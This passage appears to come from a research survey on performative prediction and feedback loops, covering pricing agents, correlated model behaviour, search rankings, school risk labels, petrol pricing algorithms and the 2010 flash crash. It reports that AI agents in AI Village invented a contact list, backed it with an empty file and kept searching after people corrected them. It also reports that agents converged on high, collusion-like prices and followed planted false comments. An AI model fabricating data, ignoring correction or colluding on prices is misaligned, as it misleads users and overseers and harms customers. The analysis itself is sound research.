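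In single runs, Bichler and colleagues also found high prices with three and four full-history agents, and with the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. They call the outcomes price regimes rather than equilibria because they did not test whether an agent could have gained by changing its strategy.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) also finds that agents tend to cooperate instead of converging to a Nash equilibrium. In one game, firms choose how much to produce, and in the other, users share network capacity. The results again depend on the prompt and the model.

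All the pricing experiments use a formula to represent customers. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source environment from Microsoft, has agents act for customers as well as sellers, and the customers' agents search, negotiate and buy. It was designed to measure welfare and vulnerability to manipulation, but researchers could also use it to study how a market changes when both sides adapt.

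### Why copies of one model matter

Learners that resemble each other have a larger joint effect than learners that don't. Suppose n agents each change their forecast by a random amount with mean zero and variance σ², and let c be the average correlation between two agents' changes. The variance of the average change is then

σ²(c + (1 − c)/n)

The second term shrinks as more agents join, but the first does not. The average forecast of 50 independent agents typically moves about a seventh as far as a single agent's forecast. If all 50 respond identically, their average moves as far as a single agent's forecast. When the agents' influence is summed instead of averaged, as in the earlier forecasting example, n identical agents move the outcome √n times as far as n independent ones.

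In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) use this formula to study trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and true value. Averaging the remainders across even a very large number of models would leave nearly half of a single model's variance, so a large group would cancel no more noise than about two independent agents. More capable models were more strongly correlated, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

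This estimate may be too high for single decisions, because the researchers averaged five answers per scenario, which removes much of each model's own randomness. The remaining variation also includes sensible reactions to information that all the models saw, such as recent price trends. Still, other evidence also suggests that models tend to respond alike. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance on a question with four options.

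Correlated responses are harmless if they are correct. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with copies of one language model, and the price followed the true value more closely. They then showed every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With these comments, the pricing error grew with the share of language-model traders, reaching five to seven times the baseline when they made up the whole market. The comments also told agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measures how readily agents follow a false instruction.

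The road experiment shows how similarly copies can behave. Of 100 agents that received the warning, 98 chose the recommended road less than a tenth of the time. Among 120 people who received it, some almost always took the recommended road and others almost always avoided it. These habits largely cancelled out, and the people's average travel time was 62 minutes. The comparison is only approximate because the people played at a different time and for a bonus.

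Ezaki and colleagues also tested giving agents in the same group different information. In groups of 20, the average travel time was 71 minutes when all agents saw yesterday's travel times and 95 minutes when all received the warning. It fell to 65 minutes when five agents received the warning and the other 15 saw the travel times, because the two messages push agents towards different roads.

People could also offset the agents' uniformity, but not everyone benefited. In a group of 15 warned agents and five people, the people learned to take the road the agents avoided, and they averaged 44 minutes while the agents averaged 80. The researchers did not mix different models under one message, so it is still unknown whether mixing them would be enough to balance the roads.

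In the pricing experiments, most differences between sellers helped customers. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language-model agent with a Q-learning one, prices stayed within 2 to 8 percent of the Nash level. But pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one hardly lowered prices, because the smaller model followed the larger one. In the asset market, mixing models made bubbles harder to predict. So using different models doesn't always protect against these problems. It helps most when agents need to make different choices, as they do on the roads.

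Agents can produce a bad joint outcome even when their choices are uncorrelated. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents decide in each round whether to request a unit of a resource that can serve only one or two of them. Requests exceeded capacity in 72.5 percent of rounds with larger models and 53.8 percent with smaller ones. If agents made requests independently at random, with average demand equal to capacity, this would happen in 26 percent of rounds with three agents and one unit, and 31 percent with four agents and two units. Mori and Johnson argue that agents that reason alike about the same history make the same choice.

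However, the scoring rule also penalizes an agent for staying out when there was room. At the symmetric Nash equilibrium of this game, independent agents would request more often and exceed capacity about 50 percent of the time in the first setting and 57 percent in the second. Correlation between agents is therefore not needed to explain the smaller models' result, although it may be needed to explain the larger models' result. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) concludes that more sophisticated agents can help or harm, depending on the ratio of capacity to population, which a developer can know before deployment.

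### When a shared belief drifts from the facts

In the experiments so far, the rules of the environment were fixed. Agents that work together also share files, notes and vocabulary, which they can change. Reid and colleagues describe a resulting failure that they call shared-understanding drift. Agents keep adapting to one another until their shared understanding no longer matches the facts or the user's task, even though each agent reasons correctly from the information it has. This can happen when a false output enters the shared files and other agents treat it as true. Agents can also gradually settle on an interpretation of the task that the user did not intend.

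One example comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. A Claude Sonnet agent asked to look it up created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. The mix of models did not prevent four agents from searching for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them that it did not exist.

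The false belief in this case resembles a performatively stable model because it fits the files that the agents produced by acting on it. The bank's self-confirming score of 15 percent persisted for the same reason. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes a similar feedback mechanism for long interactions, in which an agent's outputs return as inputs through shared memory, so one needlessly long answer makes others more likely.

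No experiment appears to have measured shared-understanding drift itself. Reid and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks test how easily other agents can talk an agent into a wrong answer, not how well the wrong belief then resists correction. Three studies measure something close to it:

- In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents saw one another's current recommendations. Their choices moved away from their independent judgment about nine times as far as people's choices did in an earlier experiment with song downloads, and about four times as far when social influence was stronger. The tasks differed, so the comparison with people is rough. The reference point is also what agents would have recommended on their own, which need not be correct.
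- *Drift No More* (2026) analyses 200 conversations among ten agents that run on Qwen3-8B. It measures how far each agent's internal state moves from its task, its role and the latest shared state, and finds that the three kinds of drift tend to occur together. But an agent that faithfully follows a shared state containing a false entry would not count as having drifted from it.
- *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) tests whether agents apply the same terms to the same events. Restricting agents to terms that pass the test reduced disagreement by 72 to 96 percent in simulations and by 51 percent with fine-tuned language models. This can detect agents that drift apart, but agents that have all adopted the same wrong meaning would pass.

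Researchers could measure the drift directly by planting a false entry in the shared files, correcting it later, and counting how many rounds the agents keep acting on it. Comparing these agents with a second group that has the same false entry, but no shared files or memory, would show how much of the delay comes from the agents' influence on one another.

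## Measurements of deployed systems

The researchers in the last section wrote the formulas that turned the agents' choices into prices and travel times, but nobody has such a formula for a live system. Fybish and Susnjak, who reviewed 84 works on performative prediction, point out that practitioners have no simple way to judge how strongly a model affects its own data. Researchers have nevertheless measured part of the feedback in web search, in schools and at petrol stations, and regulators have reconstructed one market crash almost second by second. None of these cases involves language-model agents, but two involve many programs acting on one market.

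### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a quantity that an outsider can estimate without knowing a platform's algorithm or its goals. A firm's performative power is the most that any action open to it would change its users' data, on average per user:

P = max over actions f of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is user u's current data, and z_f(u) is what it would be if the firm took action f. The investigator chooses the actions, users and distance to suit the question. For a video platform, an action could be a new ranking, and the distance could be the change in the hours a viewer spends on one genre. Because P is a maximum over actions, the measured effect of any single action gives a lower bound on P.

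Performative power, P, is related to sensitivity, ε, but ε measures how much the whole distribution changes per unit change in the model, whereas P is a total and tracks changes in individuals. These individual changes can cancel out in the distribution. If a new ranking made half the viewers swap habits with the other half, every viewer would change but the distribution would stay the same. The earth mover's distance between the data before and after an action is therefore at most P.

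A firm with little power has little to gain from steering. If the loss on a case changes by at most K when the case moves by one unit, ordinary training on past data gives a model whose performative risk is at most 4KP above the optimum, where P is the firm's power. This bound can be very loose. In the coin example with μ and ε both at 0.2, no forecast changes the chance of heads by more than 0.1, so P is 0.1. The bound is then 0.4, while the actual gap is 0.011.

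In this theory, competition reduces a firm's power, sometimes to zero. Hardt and colleagues study people who change their features to be accepted by a firm. People put no more effort into this than acceptance is worth to them over their best alternative, which limits even a monopolist's power. A monopolist comes closest to the limit if it can tailor its decisions to each person.

Now suppose two firms offer identical services and applicants go to whichever has the lower threshold. The firms undercut each other until lowering the threshold further would lose money. If one firm then raised its threshold, its applicants would go to the other and face the same threshold as before. Neither firm can profitably change anyone's behaviour, so P is zero. This result depends on the services being identical and applicants being able to switch freely.

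Hardt and colleagues also consider C firms that divide the users among themselves at random, so each has 1/C of a monopolist's power. As C grows, the symmetric Nash equilibrium approaches a model that would be stable for a monopolist. If the firms collude, their power adds up and they can choose the monopolist's optimal model.

However, joint retraining may not settle even if each firm has little power on its own, because that depends on the firms' combined influence. An investigator has to measure this combined influence to learn whether a market is stable.

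### Moving a search result

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its search results and shown its own in prominent boxes. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. A central question in the case was how many clicks a website loses when Google moves it down. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured this without Google's help in *An engine not a camera* (2024).

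The study used a Chrome extension that rearranged the search results on a participant's screen before the page became visible. For each new query, it randomly chose either the original page or one of six alternatives, which swapped two of the top three results, hid advertisements or shopping boxes, or did both. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the query.

Eighty-five people took part between September 2023 and January 2024. The researchers discarded data from each person's first four days, when participants might have been most aware of being observed, and clicks on pages that the extension couldn't read reliably. This left 45,625 clicks, almost 99 percent of them on Google.

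| Change on Google | Fall in clicks on the result that moved |
|---|---|
| First result down one place | 44% (from a click rate of 43% to 24%) |
| First result down two places | 63% (a fall of 27 points) |
| Second result down one place | 39% |
| First result down one place, with ads and shopping boxes added | 66% |

The last figure is the least certain. It comes from queries that produced a shopping box, which made up 3.2 percent of the data, or about 1,460 clicks split among the arrangements.

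Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show how an investigator could use these figures to estimate Google's power over another company. Suppose a shopping site gets 80 percent of its visits through Google, and 70 percent of those come when the site is one of the top two results. If a demotion with added boxes reduces its clicks in those positions by 53 percent on average, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 percent, of the site's traffic.

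Because the extension chose arrangements at random, differences between queries can't explain the results. But the researchers recruited participants personally or by email, so the effect could be larger or smaller for the general public. The Commission had reported a similar effect in the United Kingdom for a shift of two places.

Whichever result came first received the most clicks on average. Relevance also mattered, since Google's first choice drew more clicks in the top position than other results did there. The researchers describe all the rankings they tested as "close to performatively stable", so an algorithm that put the most-clicked result first would have kept any of them. As with the bank's two self-confirming scores, the algorithm's own records would not have shown that another ranking would have looked just as good.

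A search company can measure how clicks respond to a new ranking before launch by testing the ranking on a small share of users. This experiment doesn't give a feedback ratio, because it doesn't measure how Google's ranking responds to clicks. It also assumes that rearranging one page doesn't affect what a person does on the next. Over months, people might come to trust the top result less, and websites might change their pages to regain their positions. The long-run response could therefore differ a lot from the immediate one, as with the populations that remember earlier models.

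For a single query, a tiny change in the algorithm can make clicks jump, because it can swap two results with almost equal scores and move 19 percentage points of clicks away from the one that was first. Across millions of queries, a tiny change swaps only the pairs that were nearly tied, so total traffic can still change gradually. An update that demotes a whole category of websites, as in the Google case, moves many results at once.

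### A risk label with an uncertain effect

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gave schools an estimate of each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time and a label of low, moderate or high risk. Schools were supposed to give high-risk students extra help, in the hope that these students would graduate on time and the warnings would prove wrong. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state ran the system from 2012 to 2023 without prescribing how schools should act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what schools did.

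In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined four cohorts totaling about 215,000 eighth-graders. The risk labels sorted students well. About 97 percent of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent at moderate risk and fewer than 70 percent at high risk. These rates don't show whether the labels helped, because the students labeled high-risk were already less likely to graduate.

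To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers used the system's cutoffs. A student received a high-risk label if their estimated chance of graduating was below about 0.755. Students with scores of 0.754 and 0.756 are nearly alike but have different labels, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff would point to an effect of the label. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, fits a line to the graduation rates on each side of the cutoff and measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff.

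| Change of label | Estimated change in graduation rate | 95% confidence interval | Students near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

The high-risk label may have helped, but the data are also compatible with no effect or a slightly harmful one (p = 0.17). *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites this study as empirical evidence that graduation jumps at the cutoff, which is more than the estimate supports. If the true effect is 4.8 points, a study would need about four times as many students near the cutoff to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. That is about sixteen cohorts instead of four, more than the system ever produced.

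The analysis included only districts that logged on to the system at least once a year, so lack of use doesn't obviously explain the weak result. But schools in those districts may not have had effective help to offer, and an accurate prediction gives its maker little performative power if nobody can act on it.

Retraining can settle even if there is a real jump at the cutoff. In the threshold example from the first section, everyone has the same forecast and so crosses the threshold together, but in Wisconsin the scores are spread out. If every score fell by 0.01, about 940 students across the four cohorts would move from moderate to high risk, and at the estimated effect about 45 more of them would graduate. The statewide data would barely change, although the chance of graduating would change abruptly for a student who crossed the cutoff. A threshold disrupts retraining most when many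 people are close to it or when a new model moves many of them across it at once.

The loop is also very slow. The state retrained its models every year on the five latest cohorts with known graduation outcomes, so the model for 2020–21 learned from students who were in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16. Many other things can change in a school over that time and could easily hide a feedback effect of a few points.

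The system consistently underestimated students' chances of graduating. Among students who graduated at a rate of 80 percent, the typical score was about 0.35 for White students and 0.6 for non-White students. Most of this error probably has nothing to do with feedback, although the two are easy to confuse because students helped by a warning would also do better than predicted. The estimated effect of the label is far too small to explain gaps of 20 to 45 points, unless the label helped students far from the cutoff much more than those near it.

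Wisconsin could have measured the effect in advance by randomly assigning labels to students near the cutoff. Perdomo and colleagues describe a 2014 trial in three Midwestern states that randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt a warning system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in those schools, but the system had no effect on suspensions or the share of students with low grades. These results also suggest a weak response, but they came too late to inform Wisconsin's 2012 launch.

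### Pricing software at petrol stations

Petrol stations in Germany match the theory of many learners more closely, because competing stations adopted software that learns from the market they share. According to the trade press, this software became widely available in 2017. It sets prices using costs, competitors' prices and past sales, then learns from the results. German stations must report every price change in real time to a public database, where the software gets competitors' prices and researchers got their data.

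Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these data to study what happened to profit margins. They first had to work out which stations had adopted the software, since no public record exists. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain the method in a summary that is also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. For each station, the team looked for the week with the sharpest break in each of four behaviours:

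- the number of price changes per day
- the speed of response to competitors' price changes
- the response to changes in the price of crude oil
- the response to local weather

They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, as expected if the software caused them.

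A well-run station might be more likely both to buy software and to earn high margins, so comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading. Instead, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may subsidize or support new software, and the method assumes that this decision is unrelated to conditions at any one station. Using this method, the researchers estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 percent.

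The increase occurred only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40 percent compared with markets where none did.

The estimates changed as the study developed. Assad and the other researchers released a working paper in 2020, followed by a draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), that used three behaviours instead of four:

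| Version | Stations that count as adopters | Average rise in margins | Rise where all stations adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 working paper | – | 9% | 28% (two-station markets) |
| 2021 draft | 30% | 9% | 38% (two-station markets) |
| Final study, as summarized in 2023 | 20% | 15% | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |

The estimated share of adopters and average effect depend on how the researchers infer adoption. But in all three versions they found higher margins where every station adopted, and in both drafts they found no change in two-station markets where only one station did.

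If the stations' effects added up, as in the summed forecasting example, one adopter in a two-station market would produce about half of the 38 percent increase, but one adopter produced no measurable change. A company that tested the software at a single station would have concluded that it had no effect on the market. The response therefore jumps when the last competitor adopts, though not immediately. In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted.

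Measuring how drivers respond to prices would not have been enough to predict this rise, because it depends on how the programs respond to each other. Laboratory experiments with pricing agents could have shown that prices might rise, but not by how much in this market. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators test suspect software in simulated markets before companies use it, and look for programs that punish a competitor's price cuts.

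The researchers' explanation is that the programs learned to avoid undercutting each other. After both stations in a market had adopted the programs, each became more likely to match the other's price cuts immediately, but not its price increases. A station gains little from a price cut that its competitor matches at once. The year-long delay is also consistent with learning.

Better demand forecasts are a less convincing explanation, since they should also have helped stations without competitors, whose margins did not change significantly. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) offers a stronger alternative. It shows that software can raise prices without collusion, because it lets firms change prices more often and commit to a rule for responding to competitors. This fits the markets where all stations adopted. But in the paper's model, prices can also rise for everyone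 when only one firm has the better technology, and this did not happen at the petrol stations. Faster pricing should also have had an effect sooner than a year after adoption.

Two other explanations remain possible. Competing stations may have used the same supplier's software, which could have coordinated their prices, but the researchers couldn't see which product each station used. A brand might also have changed its general pricing policy when it introduced the software, and the researchers' method would then attribute both effects to the software. The evidence that margins rose when all competitors adopted the software is therefore stronger than the evidence that the programs learned to collude.

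### The crash of 6 May 2010

Petrol margins took about a year to rise, whereas trading programs disrupted the US stock market within minutes. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), needed almost five months to reconstruct the events. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page dates their final findings to 30 September.

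According to passages from that report reprinted by TraderPlanet, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) at 2:32 p.m. to protect its existing investments. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that each minute the company's program sold an amount equal to 9 percent of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went.

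High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within seconds, absorbed the first sales and then started selling too. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the price of the futures fell by about 3 percent between 2:41 and 2:44. Shortly afterwards, high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves, trading more than 27,000 in 14 seconds but adding only about 200 to their holdings. The mutual fund's program sold faster in response to this volume, although the volume didn't come from new buyers.

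Such a rule can make its own sales grow. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to m trades in the next minute, counting resales. The program then sells 0.09m more contracts in response, so if m is above about 11, its sales grow even without any news. The published figures aren't enough to determine m, because volume also rose for other reasons. But the high-frequency traders made about 135 trades for every contract they kept, so volume was a poor measure of how much the market could absorb.

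The program followed a fixed rule and nobody retrained it during the crash, so the theorems about retraining don't apply directly. The closest match is a policy that responds to a changing environment, as in the section on agents that act over many steps. The environment in this case was mostly other programs, and it changed faster than people could react.

Measurements from a calm day would have done little to help predict the crash. The 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of that day's E-Mini volume, and a market with plenty of buyers might have absorbed them with a small fall in price. Once buyers withdrew, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60 percent away from their values moments earlier, some at a penny and others at up to $100,000. A firm could have tested its program on past market data, but the other programs' trades in that data would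 not have changed in response to the program.

The regulators' account of the sequence is detailed, but the causes remain open to dispute. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had made investors nervous all day, and sellers were already struggling to find buyers before the program started. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official findings did not convince everyone in the industry. The regulators could trace who sold what and when, but they can't tell from these records how far prices would have fallen that afternoon if the program had slowed down as the price dropped.
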